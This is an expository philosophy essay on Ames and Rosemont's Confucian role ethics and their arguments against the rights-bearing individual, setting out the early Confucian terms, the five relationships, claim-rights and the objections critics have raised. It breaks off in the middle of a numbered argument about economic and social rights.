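# Confucian role ethics and the rights-bearing individual

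## Confucian ethics, social roles and individual rights

Confucian role ethics is an interpretation of early Chinese philosophy that two American philosophers, Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, have developed since the late 1980s. They read the early Confucian texts as describing persons who consist of the roles they live with others, such as daughter, teacher or neighbour, and who become good by living those roles well. They also argue that a good society today should be based on role-bearing persons rather than on the free and rational individual at the centre of most modern Western political thought, who holds rights regardless of his or her relationships. Liberals disagree, as do many Confucian philosophers, who think their tradition has room for rights or even needs them.

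### The early Confucians and their vocabulary

Confucius (551–479 BCE) came from Lu, a middling state in what is now Shandong. The Zhou kings had by then lost control of their realm, and regional lords fought over it. He became known as an expert in the ceremonies of the early Zhou dynasty and believed that reviving them would restore order. When he was about fifty, an attempt to return power to Lu's legitimate ducal house failed. He then spent some fifteen years travelling between states, looking unsuccessfully for a ruler who would employ him.

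Confucius's ideas survive mainly in the *Analects*, an anthology of about five hundred short passages. In *The Analects of Confucius*, an annotated teaching translation, Eno (2015) explains that the book grew over two or three centuries and that modern scholars trust little if any of it as a record of Confucius's own words. Anyone who claims to recover "Confucius's view" of persons, as Ames and Rosemont do, is therefore interpreting the work of many people.

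Mencius (Mengzi in Chinese) lived from roughly 380 to 300 BCE, by Eno's (2016) estimate in *Mencius*. He became an adviser to the king of Qi and resigned in despair after the king used his reputation to justify a war of conquest. Xunzi, the last of the three great classical Confucians, lived in the third century BCE. Mencius taught that people are naturally inclined to goodness, while Xunzi thought that ritual and teaching had to remake them.

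Confucian ethics depends on a few terms that are hard to translate. Ren (仁), humaneness or benevolence, is the most general term of praise in the *Analects*, and the disciples repeatedly ask Confucius to define it. Ames and Rosemont translate it as "consummate conduct" because they take it to describe how a person acts with others, not an inner trait. Without ren, the outward forms of good behaviour (li) are useless: "If a man is not ren, what can he do with li?"

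Li (禮), or ritual propriety, covers those forms, from court protocol and funerals to everyday manners. Confucius contrasts it with government by punishment. People whom a ruler keeps in line with penalties will dodge the penalties and feel no shame, he says, but people whom he guides with virtue and li will have a sense of shame and, in Eno's translation, "fulfill their roles". (Other translators have them reform or correct themselves, so the line is weak evidence for a doctrine of roles.)

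Xiao (孝) is filial piety, which Ames and Rosemont translate as "family reverence". Confucius complains that his contemporaries use the word to mean only that children should provide for their parents. He points out that people also provide for dogs and horses, so providing for parents without respect is no different. One of his disciples calls xiao and respect for elders the roots of ren, which is why the family matters so much in what follows.

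Yi (義) is appropriateness, or doing what is right in the situation. Someone who sees a chance to profit shows yi by first considering whether taking it would be right. Junzi (君子) originally meant a prince, but the *Analects* mostly uses it for an exemplary person, whom Confucius describes as "inclusive and not a partisan". None of these words means "a right", a point Rosemont emphasizes.

### The five relationships

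The standard list of Confucian roles comes from Mencius, in an argument with a man who thought rulers should grow their own food. Mencius replies that the sage kings had more urgent work. Even after people had enough to eat, they lived little better than animals, so the sage king Yao appointed a minister to teach them five relationships and the quality proper to each. The *Book of Rites*, a later compilation, gives a duty for each person in the first four relationships.

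| Relationship | Its proper quality in Mencius | Duty of the first party | Duty of the second party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Affection | Kindness | Filial reverence |
| Ruler and minister | Righteousness (yi) | Humaneness | Loyalty |
| Husband and wife | Proper division | Righteousness | Compliance |
| Elder and younger | Precedence | Gentleness | Deference |
| Friend and friend | Faithfulness | Keeping faith | Keeping faith |

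The duties are mutual, but only friends owe each other the same thing. Loyalty is different from obedience. When asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius answers that one must not deceive him but must be willing to offend him. Wives have less freedom to object. Mencius describes a mother who tells her daughter on her wedding day never to disobey her husband, and he adds that compliance is the proper way of a wife. Rosemont concedes that the classical texts place women in basically subordinate roles, and that a modern role ethics would have to change this.

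Governments could also revise the list of relations in favor of superiors. Kenyon College's *The Modification of the Confucian "Five Relations"* compares Mencius's version with Japan's 1890 Imperial Rescript on Education. Between parent and child, the Rescript replaces "affection", which both can feel, with "filial piety", which only the child owes. Between ruler and minister, it replaces "rightness" with loyalty and filial piety. Not every change favored the superior, since "differentiation" between husband and wife became "harmony". Still, a list of roles leaves much of what people owe each other undefined, and those in power may be the ones who define it.

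### What a claim-right is

A father may have a duty to be kind to his son without the son having any right to kindness. Deciding whether early Confucian roles contain rights therefore requires a more exact definition of a right, one that distinguishes having a right from benefiting from someone else's duty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, one party has a claim on another exactly when the second has a duty *to the first* to do something. So a nine-year-old pupil whose teacher is supposed to teach her fractions has a claim-right to the lesson if the teacher or the school owes it to her.

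The teacher could owe his duty to teach only to the school that pays him. If he slept through the lesson, he would be doing wrong and the school could complain, but the pupil would lose out without being wronged. If he owed the lesson to the pupil, he would have wronged her, and she could expect an apology or some attempt to make it up to her. Some duties are owed to no one in particular. A rich person who ought to give to charity, for example, does not normally owe the money to any one poor person.

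A permission is weaker than a claim. The pupil may read ahead in the textbook if she has no duty to refrain, but nobody has to help her. An important interest also differs from a claim. She would gain a lot from having the most gifted teacher in the country, but that does not give her a claim to one. Her parents may be counting on her to keep the family shop's accounts one day, but the teacher does not owe them the lesson just because they would benefit.

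Philosophers have argued for centuries over what rights do for the people who hold them. According to will theorists, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, including the power to cancel it. This view has trouble explaining a child's right to schooling, since she cannot normally release the school from its duty to teach her. Interest theorists hold that rights serve the holder's interests, so they can easily say that the child has a right to be taught.

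The definition does not mention autonomy. It requires two parties, one of whom owes a duty to the other. That duty can arise from a relationship, as an employee's claim to her wages arises from her contract. Other claims hold against everybody, such as a child's claim not to be abused. Ames and Rosemont criticize rights that people supposedly have just by being human. A claim that a pupil has on her teacher because he is her teacher seems much less foreign to role ethics.

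### What it means to be the unit of a good society

Ames and Rosemont in effect propose replacing the individual with the role-bearing person as the unit of a good society. The word "unit" is ambiguous, and different arguments rely on different meanings.

Institutions can be designed around individuals or around the relationships between them. A pension scheme can pay each citizen separately or pay households. A school can treat pupils as separate recipients of lessons, or keep a teacher with the same class for years because the tie between them matters.

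It can also mean what people count when they judge how well a society is doing. They might count how many individuals can read and have enough to eat, or instead how many families stay together or how many old people have visitors.

Finally, it can mean whoever may complain when something goes wrong. In Shun and Wong's collection *Confucian Ethics*, the American philosopher Craig Ihara illustrates this with basketball. A point guard fails to pass to the centre, who is unmarked under the basket. The guard has played badly, and any teammate may say so. Saying that the centre also had a *right* to the ball would make her the injured party, with a grievance that the others lack. Ihara thinks that this claim is out of place in a team, and that roles can carry duties without individual rights.

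One of these meanings can apply without the others. A government could design its care services around families, judge those services by how each old person fares, and let any old person bring a complaint against her own relatives. So an argument for designing care around families does not show that a neglected grandmother should have to wait for a relative to speak up for her. Liberals worry most about who can bring a complaint. Much of Ames and Rosemont's case concerns inequality and what makes a life go well, which bears more directly on how services are designed and judged.

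### How the dispute developed

The modern argument starts with Herbert Fingarette, an American philosopher whose *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972) argued that people become fully human together through ritual. Rosemont took from him the idea that there can be no human beings unless there are at least two. In 1988 Ames published "Rites as Rights", which offered li as a Confucian alternative to rights, and Rosemont published a critique of rights in the same volume. Rosemont's "Rights-Bearing Individuals and Role-Bearing Persons" appeared in 1991 in a collection honouring Fingarette. In *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), Rosemont and Ames name that essay as the origin of their theory.

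Diplomats then took up a similar question. In 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok and issued a joint declaration ahead of the UN World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. In *Human Rights and Confucian Values*, Buljan (2025) quotes the Vienna speech of Liu Huaqiu, the head of the Chinese delegation. Liu argued that human rights are a product of history, that countries at different stages of development understand them differently, and that nobody should make economic aid conditional on one country's model. Singapore's former prime minister Lee Kuan Yew was among those who joined the dispute over "Asian values" that grew around such claims. Critics called the appeal to these values a cover for authoritarian rule. Buljan gives Liu a more philosophical reply, arguing that where an idea comes from does not determine how widely it holds.

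It is debatable how far role ethics belongs with the governments' case. Shun and Wong report that Rosemont, in his essay for their 2004 collection, credits Malaysia and Singapore with doing more than the United States, and in less time, to promote values that most liberals share. But he and Ames mainly object that the ideal of individual freedom gives libertarians a moral defence of inequality, especially in America. They also acknowledge that they have benefited from liberal theories all their lives, and that philosophers in countries without those benefits might not want to attack the theories so freely.

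The full statements of the position came later, in Ames's *Confucian Role Ethics: A Vocabulary* (2011), Rosemont's *Against Individualism* (2015), their joint essays (2016), and Ames's *Human Becomings* (2021), published four years after Rosemont's death. Meanwhile, the wider debate has revived. Buljan, drawing on Daniel Ho's work, attributes this to China's rise and to disenchantment with Western democracies.

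### Five Confucian positions on rights

Confucianism has a "fraught and internally contested" relationship with human rights, writes the American philosopher Stephen Angle (2013) in *Contemporary Confucian and Islamic Approaches to Democracy and Human Rights*. His 2012 book, *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy*, introduces the main parties to the debate and, as Low (2013) notes in *Angle Authors Book on Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy*, takes a side. Confucians in this debate can take any of five positions, which range from rejecting human rights to fully accepting them.

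- **Replacement.** Roles and ritual can do the useful work of rights, and do it better. This is Ames and Rosemont's position, although Rosemont later allowed for a conception of rights that starts from related persons instead of autonomous ones.
- **Fallback.** Rights have a use when people refuse to meet their responsibilities, and otherwise should stay in the background. Ihara holds a version of this, and the Hong Kong political philosopher Joseph Chan is its best-known defender.
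- **Overlap.** Confucianism and human rights start from different ideas of the person and still agree on much of what people should have. Buljan argues for this, and calls the choice between Chinese and Western values a false dichotomy.
- **Confucian grounds.** Some rights follow from things Confucians already care about. David Wong, Shun's co-editor, begins with the official's duty to speak up for the common good. He argues that a protected right to speak serves the same purpose, because it helps a community settle disagreements about that good peacefully.
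- **Growth.** The tradition has to develop new institutions, rights among them, if everyone is to have a real chance of becoming good. Angle defends this under the name of progressive Confucianism. *Replacing Liberal Confucianism with Progressive Confucianism* stresses the design of institutions and the criticism of harmful rituals, and denies that the resulting resemblance to other progressive movements is simple borrowing.

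The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, writing from outside the tradition, fits none of these positions neatly. In his essay for Shun and Wong's collection, he points to a contradiction between the view of Mencius and Xunzi that everyone has the potential for goodness and the hierarchies of Confucian society, which in practice denied that potential to great numbers of people. He thinks a distinctively Confucian notion of rights might help address this contradiction. But Confucians also have to live under modern states and alongside multinational corporations. He suspects that they will need the Western notion as well to deal with these institutions, and so may end up leading double lives with a different idea of rights in each.

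## Ames and Rosemont on persons as the roles they live

Ames and Rosemont would replace rights because they think rights were designed for a kind of person who does not exist. Rosemont described the alternative in his 1991 essay, which he and Ames reprint in their joint book. He imagines asking the ghost of Confucius, "Who am I?" The ghost answers that Henry Rosemont, Jr. is obviously the son of Henry, Sr. and Sally Rosemont. That relationship began when he was born and changed his parents' lives as well as his own, and their deaths only partly diminish it. He is also a husband, father, grandfather, brother, friend, neighbour, teacher, student and colleague.

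Rosemont treats his roles as a complete account of who he is, not just as facts about him that most people would accept: "I am the totality of roles I live in relation to specific others." Once we specify all the roles and their connections, he says, there are "few discernible loose threads" for piecing together a free and choosing self. "Few" allows for a small remainder, but the later writings do not. Ames (2010), in *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, denies that we would find any core self if we peeled away a person's family and community relations.

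The connections between roles matter as much as the roles themselves. Rosemont is "Samantha's father" to his daughter, but also to her friends and teachers, and one day to her husband and his parents. Being a father also affects what sort of husband he is. If his wife died, Rosemont says, his friends, both men and women, would see and treat him somewhat differently. A bachelor friend, for example, might invite him on a three-month summer cruise, but wouldn't have done so while Rosemont was married. He concludes that when some of his roles change, others must change too, "literally making me a different person".

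The cruise example is good evidence that roles depend on one another, and that a man's options depend on who other people take him to be. It is weaker evidence that the widower is a different person, since the friend presumably wants the company of the man he already knows. The widower also has not simply lost a role, because if a son remains a son after his parents die, a widower should remain in some sense his wife's husband.

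Rosemont also infers that people don't become who they are by their own efforts alone. Becoming a good person takes a great deal of work, but only Rosemont's students can make his life as a teacher significant, and only his wife can make his life as a husband significant.

### Living a role and playing one

Rosemont and Ames say that people "live" their roles because "play" would suggest someone like an actor, who exists before the part and after it. Ames explains the point with an analogy from the American philosopher William James. People blame a cold day on the climate, as if the climate were a separate thing that caused the weather, when "climate" is only a name for a certain group of days. Ames thinks the words "self" and "soul" mislead us in the same way, because we see that a person's conduct is coherent across his roles and invent a further thing to explain why.

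Ames agrees that persons are embodied. He is Bonnie's husband, Jason and Austin's father and Rosemont's long-time collaborator, and he lives all of these roles in a body. Early Confucians treated the body as an inheritance, which counters the objection that it belongs to one person and goes with him from role to role. According to the *Classic of Family Reverence*, we receive our hair and skin from our parents, and xiao begins with keeping them from injury. In the *Analects*, the dying Master Zeng, a disciple of Confucius, tells his students to look at his feet and hands. He says that only now can he be sure he has kept his body from harm.

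Roles are also supposed to tell people how to behave. Rosemont and Ames take it as a fact that human beings live in association with each other, and they say that roles specify the form of that association. Calling someone a teacher describes her relation to her pupils, but it also supplies a standard, because a teacher can be good or bad. The philosopher Bill Haines, commenting on Angle's blog post *On Confucian Role Ethics*, compares this with an argument by the British philosopher Peter Geach, who held that "good" means little until we add a noun. A good knife and a good friend have almost nothing in common, but anyone who knows what a friend is has some idea of what a good one does.

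Rosemont and Ames think that roles give clearer guidance than virtues do. When we see someone take a risk, we may not know whether she is brave, foolhardy or just not thinking, but we can easily recognize our own mother, even when she is behaving badly. This is true, but a new mother needs to recognize *good* mothering, which may be as hard to identify as courage. Angle similarly says, in the discussion under his post, that if a father is going wrong, it is not enough to tell him to be a better father.

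Rosemont and Ames answer that people work out what a role requires by attending to the particular relationship, including its history. A son deciding whether to move his aged mother into a nursing home may believe at thirty-five that the move would be best for his wife, children and co-workers. He may also be content for his children to do the same to him one day, and so could will his decision as a general rule, as Kant's ethics requires. At sixty he is losing his own vigour, understands better what such places do to people, and may no longer want his children to follow that rule. Rosemont and Ames think that people who rely on universal moral theories can easily miss this change. A utilitarian could reply that the son has simply learned more about nursing homes. But they are right that he learned it by growing older as both a son and a father, and that a moral theory should address how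 people come to know such things.

### Human becomings

Ames adds a theory of how persons develop. He says Greek philosophers asked what a human being *is*, and their most persistent answer was that each of us has a ready-made soul from the start. In the Confucian classics, the question is how someone *becomes* fully human. He therefore prefers to call people "human becomings".

Confucians do talk about human nature, and Mencius compares it to a growing plant. This is an obvious difficulty for the view that persons are the roles they live, because a seed seems to contain its future. Ames replies that what a seed becomes depends on its surroundings as much as on the seed. Without a great deal of care, he writes, most acorns become squirrels, most corn becomes cows, most eggs become omelettes and most apples become compost. He draws on Tang Junyi, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher who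 thought the most important thing about human nature is its capacity for change.

A person's surroundings can include more than his family. Ames cites the legendary Shun, whose father was morally deficient. Shun could still learn from the example of the emperor Yao, and he became a sage by cultivating good habits.

Ames calls this account of a person "focus-field". The field is everything a person is related to, from her family and community to the whole cosmos. The person is a focus of that field, where all these relations come together in one particular way. On this view, we have to start with the field to understand her, rather than understand her first and add her relationships afterwards. Each person also shapes the field, because a family is only as good as what each of its members makes of their place in it. In *Human Becomings*, Ames (2020) argues that the case for calling Confucian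 ethics a role ethics depends largely on this conception of the person.

Some of his evidence is thin. He points out that where English speakers say "everybody, please stand up", Chinese speakers say *dajia*, literally "big family". He takes this to show that Chinese speakers see the family, not the individual, as the smallest social unit. But an American can address a room as "folks" without holding a theory of the person, and an idiom can stay in use long after people have given up whatever belief produced it.

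If persons are made of relationships, morality has to be about improving relationships. Rosemont and Ames hold a strong version of this view, calling growth in relationships the very substance of morality. On their view, the moral question in any situation is what would make the particular relations involved better or worse. They accordingly describe ren as being good *at*, good *to* and good *with*. But two business partners may grow closer by cheating everyone else, so Ames and Rosemont need some view about which kinds of growth count as improvement. Angle argues that their theory needs at least a commitment to interdependence being *good*, and that the fact that people are interdependent does not supply one.

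Ames and Rosemont also claim that people are more unique if there is no self beneath their roles. A human nature shared by everyone would make the differences between us comparatively superficial, but there is no such shared nature if a person is just a set of relations to particular people. Even two sisters with the same parents have different relations, since their friends and children are different and each has the other as a sister.

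This gives everyone a unique description, as a passport number does, but people who value individuality usually also want some say in what makes them different. Uniqueness is also in tension with guidance. Being a father can guide Rosemont because fathers have something in common, but what makes him unique is being Samantha's father in particular. Haines notices this when he compares role ethics with Geach, whose argument depends on general kinds. One of Ames's former students, commenting on Angle's follow-up post, *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, would rather call the theory "relational" ethics, because "role" sounds too static. Another commenter objects that the classical texts emphasize types of relationship, such as father and son, and that shared rituals govern how people conduct them. The theory seems to need general roles for its standards and particular relationships for its account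 of who someone is.

### The argument from missing words

Much of the case that the early Confucians had no notion of a rights-bearing individual rests on their vocabulary. In the 1991 essay and a later one on translation, the argument that Rosemont and Ames give runs roughly as follows:

1. Classical Chinese has no word for "moral". It also has none for "rights", "autonomy", "choice", "duty" or "ought".
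2. Concepts come in clusters. Modern philosophers cannot discuss what is moral without using most of these other words.
3. An interpreter should not credit writers with a concept unless their texts contain a word for it.
4. The early Confucians therefore had no rights-based morality and were not moral philosophers in the modern sense.

Rosemont and Ames illustrate what a cluster is with Chaucer's England, where people judged conduct by its honour and used words such as "villein", "varlet" and "liegeful". We no longer use most of these words, and we cannot recover their meanings one at a time. The Confucian cluster centres on ren and includes li, xiao, yi and junzi. Readers who expect the modern cluster will wonder why Confucius never discusses freedom or moral dilemmas, and may conclude that he was naive. Rosemont and Ames think he was describing human conduct in other terms.

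The third premise is the doubtful one, and it has a stronger and a weaker version. In 1991 Rosemont wrote that people whose language has no term for "moral" "cannot logically have any moral principles". This does not follow, because villagers can hold the moral principle that nobody may steal, whoever they are and whatever they stand to gain, without having a word that classifies such rules separately from table manners.

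The later essay turns the premise into a rule for interpreting texts. Rosemont and Ames say it is dangerous to assume that foreign writers had our ideas when they did not have our words. They know that some philosophers will find this "unfair to babies", who seem to have concepts before they can talk. They also allow that an interpreter may sometimes credit an author with a concept he has no word for, if that makes better sense of the text. But they argue that in this case a whole cluster of more than fifteen related words is missing, which is harder to dismiss as an accident than one missing word. This argument is better than the one from 1991, though it shows only that the concept was probably absent, not that it must have been.

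Ames and Rosemont do not follow their own rule strictly. Rosemont lists "duty" and "ought" among the missing words, yet he says that Confucians follow the human Way by fulfilling the obligations that their relationships define. He could fairly answer that "obligation" is the nearest English word for something the texts express differently. But then a defender of rights could likewise look for claim-rights in the *Analects* by looking for duties owed *to* someone, whatever the Confucians called them. Rosemont and Ames also acknowledge that ancient Greek, too, lacked a number of these modern terms, yet they find individualism in Aristotle.

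Scholars also disagree somewhat about which words are missing. D. C. Lau, one of the best-known translators of the *Analects*, translates yi variously as "right", "duty" and "moral". Rosemont admits that yi is the best candidate for a Chinese word for morality, if there has to be one, but he replies that anyone who proposes it must also find Chinese words for "choice", "rights" and "subjective". That follows only if morality cannot be separated from these other modern concepts, so his reply relies again on the second premise. He is noticeably less confident about choice. He says the Confucians speak of will and resolve instead, and he recommends translating xin, the seat of both thought and feeling, as "heart/mind", partly because it makes the claim that they had no concept of choice "somewhat less perverse".

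The argument does make it likely that no early Confucian had a *theory* of rights, which few people would dispute. It leaves open whether their ethics contains duties that one person owes to another, and later Confucians could still learn the concept of rights. Rosemont and Ames accept that Chinese speakers have all the resources they need to give a fair account of the God of Abraham, though their language has no term for him. Rosemont also expected some Western concepts to survive and others to need stretching. By 2020 Ames had stretched two of the missing words, "autonomy" and "choice", in a chapter of *Human Becomings* called "Relational Autonomy and Thick Choices".

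### Virtue ethics, collectivism and the communitarians

Rosemont and Ames report that most comparative philosophers who have considered the matter classify Confucius as a virtue ethicist. Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and asks which character traits make someone a good person. Rosemont and Ames object that such traits belong to an individual, who can often practise them alone. A man dining by himself can show temperance by refusing a third helping of dessert, and he can test his courage by skydiving. But nobody can be a good brother by himself, so to judge how well someone lives a role, we also have to look at the other person in the relationship.

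Ames and Rosemont prefer the term "virtuosity", and compare it to a string quartet. Each musician plays distinctively, and together they produce something none could have produced alone.

This comparison's reading of Aristotle is open to challenge. Rosemont and Ames mention in a note that MacIntyre, faced with a similar criticism, denied that community was incidental for Aristotle, citing a passage in the *Politics* that he takes to mean that human beings can develop only through the relationships of the household and the political community. Angle, in *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, doubts that today's virtue ethicists treat the individual as foundational in any objectionable way. He also notes that Ames wants to redescribe virtue as virtuosity more than abolish it, and suggests that "virtuosity ethics" and virtue ethics may be two species of the same genus.

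The former student of Ames thinks Confucian ethics would again be treated as secondary if it became one more variety of virtue ethics. Introductory textbooks already include little from 2,500 years of Chinese ethics. Angle worries instead that if Confucian ethics is put in a class of its own, Confucian and Western ethicists will learn nothing from each other. Both are arguing mostly about how to get Confucians a hearing, and someone could agree with either without changing their interpretation of any passage in the *Analects*.

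The focus on roles that gives role ethics its name could also be a reason to call Confucianism a virtue ethics. Another commenter cites a 2002 article in which the philosopher Daniel Star asks whether Confucianism is a form of care ethics, which starts from particular relationships between people. Star says no, because the classical texts concentrate on *repeatable* roles, a focus he takes to be characteristic of virtue ethics.

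People who hear that persons are not individuals tend to suspect collectivism. Rosemont and Ames attribute this suspicion to a habit of thinking that the only options are the autonomous individual and a faceless collective. They reject Marxist, Stalinist and fascist collectivism outright. A collective can replace one member with another who does the same job, but a daughter cannot replace her father, even with someone more efficient. Ames says that the basic unit for Confucius is "this particular person in this particular family", and he considers the family in general as abstract as the solitary individual.

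Ames and Rosemont count even Michael Sandel, Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor as individualists, though these three are known as communitarians and criticized liberals for ignoring how far communities make people who they are. Ames and Rosemont think this criticism does not go far enough. They say that philosophers of every school have admitted that society shapes us but have seldom taken our social ties to be part of the essence of being human.

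Ames and Rosemont distinguish role ethics from individualism most clearly when they discuss a friend, the American philosopher Joel Kupperman. Kupperman compares the self to a collage that a child begins to assemble from its parents and later adds to from its community. Ames and Rosemont admire this view but still call it individualism, because Kupperman believes that the finished self is separate, so we can describe and evaluate it without mentioning anyone else. According to role ethics, we can never do this. By that standard, a thinker may believe that society has almost unlimited influence over people and still count as an individualist.

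The test also picks out Marxists, care ethicists and the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, all of whom Rosemont and Ames list with Rawls. Such a broad category makes role ethics look very original. But Rosemont and Ames's political argument requires everyone in the category to share the faults of libertarianism, which is hard to believe of such a varied group.

### Whether the reading fits the *Analects*

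Rosemont and Ames came to their view while translating. They kept finding passages about how people behave as children, ministers or friends, but none that described these people in terms of freedom or autonomy. Very few passages discussed anyone outside their close relationships. This is better evidence of what interested the compilers of the *Analects* than of what they thought a person was, because a book of advice on family life and government would constantly mention fathers and ministers whatever theory of the person its compilers held.

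In *On Confucian Role Ethics*, Angle says that Ames and Rosemont's reading rests on two premises, the first being that early Confucians thought in terms of processes and particular cases, without fixed essences or independent principles. One commenter replies that the *Analects* contains general formulas, such as the rule against doing to others what you do not want yourself. Rosemont and Ames call this a generalization, not a principle. They say that a single counterexample refutes a principle, but only a better generalization can defeat a generalization. Their interpretation is possible, though nothing in the rule limits it to most cases or to people with whom one shares a role.

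Haines raises a different problem. When Confucius talks about ruling, he mostly explains how to secure things nearly everyone wants from a government. If so, the standard for a good ruler comes from the benefits of his rule, and the role is a means to them.

Mencius is harder to reconcile with role ethics than Confucius is. He says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and not from a wish to please the child's parents. The philosopher Yong Huang takes this as an example of concern for others that does not come from love of family. Rosemont and Ames reply that Huang is wrong to find separate individuals in Mencius, for whom, they say, even our first moral feelings belong to a life within a family. They may well be right about where the feelings come from, but the child is a stranger, and the bystander feels alarm without having any role that connects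 them.

Angle's second premise concerns strategy. Ames and Rosemont choose to emphasize the differences between Confucian and Western ethics, though they do not deny that the two have things in common. They do this because comparisons with Aristotle often end by listing what Confucius lacks but rarely list what Aristotle lacks. They also have a political motive. They believe that individualism stands in the way of social justice, and they write that they would do the early Confucians "no favors" by finding it in them, since we would then read the *Analects* only out of antiquarian interest. This makes sense as a reason for studying role ethics, but it is not evidence about what anyone believed in ancient China, where an author could have held a view that later proved unhelpful.

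Ames and Rosemont say that every generation reshapes the classics to its own needs, and they include themselves. They also distinguish the claim that role ethics is the best interpretation of the early Confucians from the claim that a modified role ethics deserves our allegiance now. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, in which case Ames and Rosemont would deserve more of the credit for role ethics and Confucius would deserve less.

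## Ames and Rosemont against the rights-bearing individual

Most of Rosemont and Ames's reasons for adopting role ethics today are objections to seeing people as free, rational and autonomous individuals. They think that this view does practical damage, that such individuals cannot cooperate for the common good, and that a society of them will never accept that everyone has a right to schooling or health care.

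### Four harms

In the introduction to their joint book, Rosemont and Ames list four "pernicious effects" of foundational individualism. The one they return to most often is political. Libertarians believe that a just state protects people's freedom and property and does little else, so it may not tax the rich to make society more equal. They defend this by saying that a person's worth lies in her freedom to run her own life. According to Rosemont and Ames, conservative, liberal and socialist critics of libertarianism share this view of a person's worth, so a libertarian can always answer that she is the one taking it seriously.

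A libertarian needs to show that freedom includes keeping nearly everything one earns, but the critics can value autonomy highly without believing that. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, is an example. In his 1991 essay, Rosemont introduces Rawls by quoting his first principle of justice, which gives everyone the same basic liberties. He does not mention there that Rawls's second principle allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls gave the basic liberties priority, but he did not count unlimited freedom of contract among them, so they do not prevent redistribution.

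Rosemont and Ames admit that they may be wrong, and that some individualist theory may yet offer the stronger moral case for sharing wealth, but they say they have seen no plausible candidates. Since they name Rawls among the philosophers they reject, they should explain why his theory isn't a plausible candidate.

Ames and Rosemont also complain that Western intellectuals can imagine no alternative to individualism except a faceless collective. People who think this way treat a community as something separate individuals have formed by agreement, and regard social arrangements as just only if such individuals would agree to them. Rosemont compares them to astronomers who believed the sun went round the earth. Those astronomers, he says, could not seriously consider that their system was fundamentally wrong until Copernicus offered another.

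This may explain why many Western philosophers have ignored Confucian ethics, but it isn't evidence that they are mistaken, because people can take a true belief for granted as easily as a false one. The comparison with astronomy also supports the opposite conclusion. Ibn al-Haytham, a scholar in Cairo, published serious objections to the old system five centuries before Copernicus, so people can apparently find deep faults in a theory before they have a replacement.

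Rosemont and Ames also say that individualism fails by its own standard. People who pursue their own interests at others' expense seldom benefit, and people who sacrifice themselves for others give those others very little. They point out that a good bottle of wine is better with friends than alone, and that a good teacher and a good student can only emerge together. They conclude that your welfare and your neighbour's are "coterminous and mutually entailing".

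The wine and classroom examples are well chosen, but having rights doesn't require anyone to drink alone. The general claim is also too strong. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger makes a real sacrifice, and the stranger may gain years of life. Two brothers who both want their late father's farm have conflicting interests, however close they are, and a society needs some way to deal with such conflicts.

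Finally, Rosemont and Ames claim that individualism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the more people think of themselves as self-interested individuals making contracts with one another, the more they behave that way. This would be the most worrying of the four harms, because believing a false theory of persons could slowly make it true. The claim is plausible, since people learn from their culture what behaviour is normal. But Rosemont and Ames offer little evidence for it. They blame the anxiety, alienation and violence of city life directly on dysfunctional families and a failure to build real communities, and they do not compare more individualistic cities with less individualistic ones.

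One of Rosemont's former students disputes his facts in an affectionate review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He points out that violent crime has fallen in developed countries since at least the 1990s, and in Europe since at least the fifteenth century. Rosemont holds that individualism took hold over roughly the same centuries. The reviewer also credits economic freedom and individualism with much of the improvement in human welfare, but a correlation cannot establish that either. Alienation could also have grown while murder declined. Still, if individualism does make people violent, something else must have more than offset that effect.

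### The streets of New York

In the 1991 essay, Rosemont makes a tighter argument, which he takes from the theory of collective action associated with the American economist Mancur Olson. He describes the streets of New York as filthy, full of drugs and dangerous. Everyone would benefit from reclaiming them, including people who did nothing to help, because nobody can be kept off a public street. A rational and self-interested New Yorker therefore decides not to help, since she can enjoy the streets anyway if they are cleaned up and has saved herself the trouble if they aren't. Everyone reasons this way, so nobody helps and everyone is worse off.

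To see why she is stuck, suppose a thousand people live on a street, and each could spend an afternoon cleaning it, at a cost of $20. Each afternoon's work improves the street by an amount worth ten cents to every resident. If everyone helps, each resident gets a benefit of $100 at a cost of $20. But whatever the others do, a resident who stays at home saves $20 and loses only the ten cents that her own work would have brought her. If everyone stays at home, each is $80 worse off than if everyone had helped.

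This is a real problem, but only for selfish people. Rosemont openly adds self-interest to the picture of the free and rational individual, on the grounds that virtually all thinkers since Hobbes have done so. In a later paper on human rights, he concedes that self-interest is "not strictly entailed" by that picture. Kant, one of that paper's main targets, thought that an action done purely from self-interest had no moral worth. A woman who has a right to stay at home may still go out and sweep, because rights limit what people may do to one another but leave open what they care about.

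Even thoroughly selfish residents could vote for a compulsory charge of $20 each to hire street cleaners, since each of them would come out $80 ahead. Rosemont says that every attempt to escape such paradoxes has failed, and he has a point if he means that selfish people cannot escape them without coercion. Selfish people would also rather leave it to others to organise the vote and see that the officials do their jobs, but cities do collect taxes and clean streets.

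Rosemont suggests that "families, friends, and neighbors might" succeed where separate individuals fail. On one street they might well, because people who know each other would be embarrassed to watch from the window while the others swept, and some would enjoy the company. But New York has more than eight million inhabitants, and most of them are strangers to one another. Families can be free riders too, since a devoted father might keep his own front steps clean for his children and leave the corner to everyone else.

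Rosemont also predicted that New York's streets would only get worse until some new, or very old, ways of thinking about ethics and politics caught on. But the city became much safer over the following decades, even though Americans did not noticeably take up Confucian ideas.

### The cost of other people's rights

Rosemont's most important argument concerns the difference between two groups of rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. First-generation rights are civil and political, such as freedom of speech and religion. Second-generation rights, which the Declaration covers in Articles 22 to 27, are economic, social and cultural, and include education, work and health care. In the later paper, Rosemont argues that anyone who bases rights on the autonomous individual will find these two groups in conflict:

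1. An autonomous individual is free to pursue her own projects, so long as she does not violate anyone else's rights.
2. Other people's first-generation rights hardly get in her way, because 99 per cent of the time she can respect them simply by ignoring those people. They have a right to speak, but not to make her listen.
3. Second-generation rights require more of her. Schools, medicines and houses "do not fall from the sky", so somebody has to make them or pay for them.
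4. To whatever extent she is obliged to help provide these things, she is not free to pursue her own projects.
5. If she thinks of people as autonomous individuals above all, and believes she can get these goods for herself, she can always refuse to recognise a right to them.

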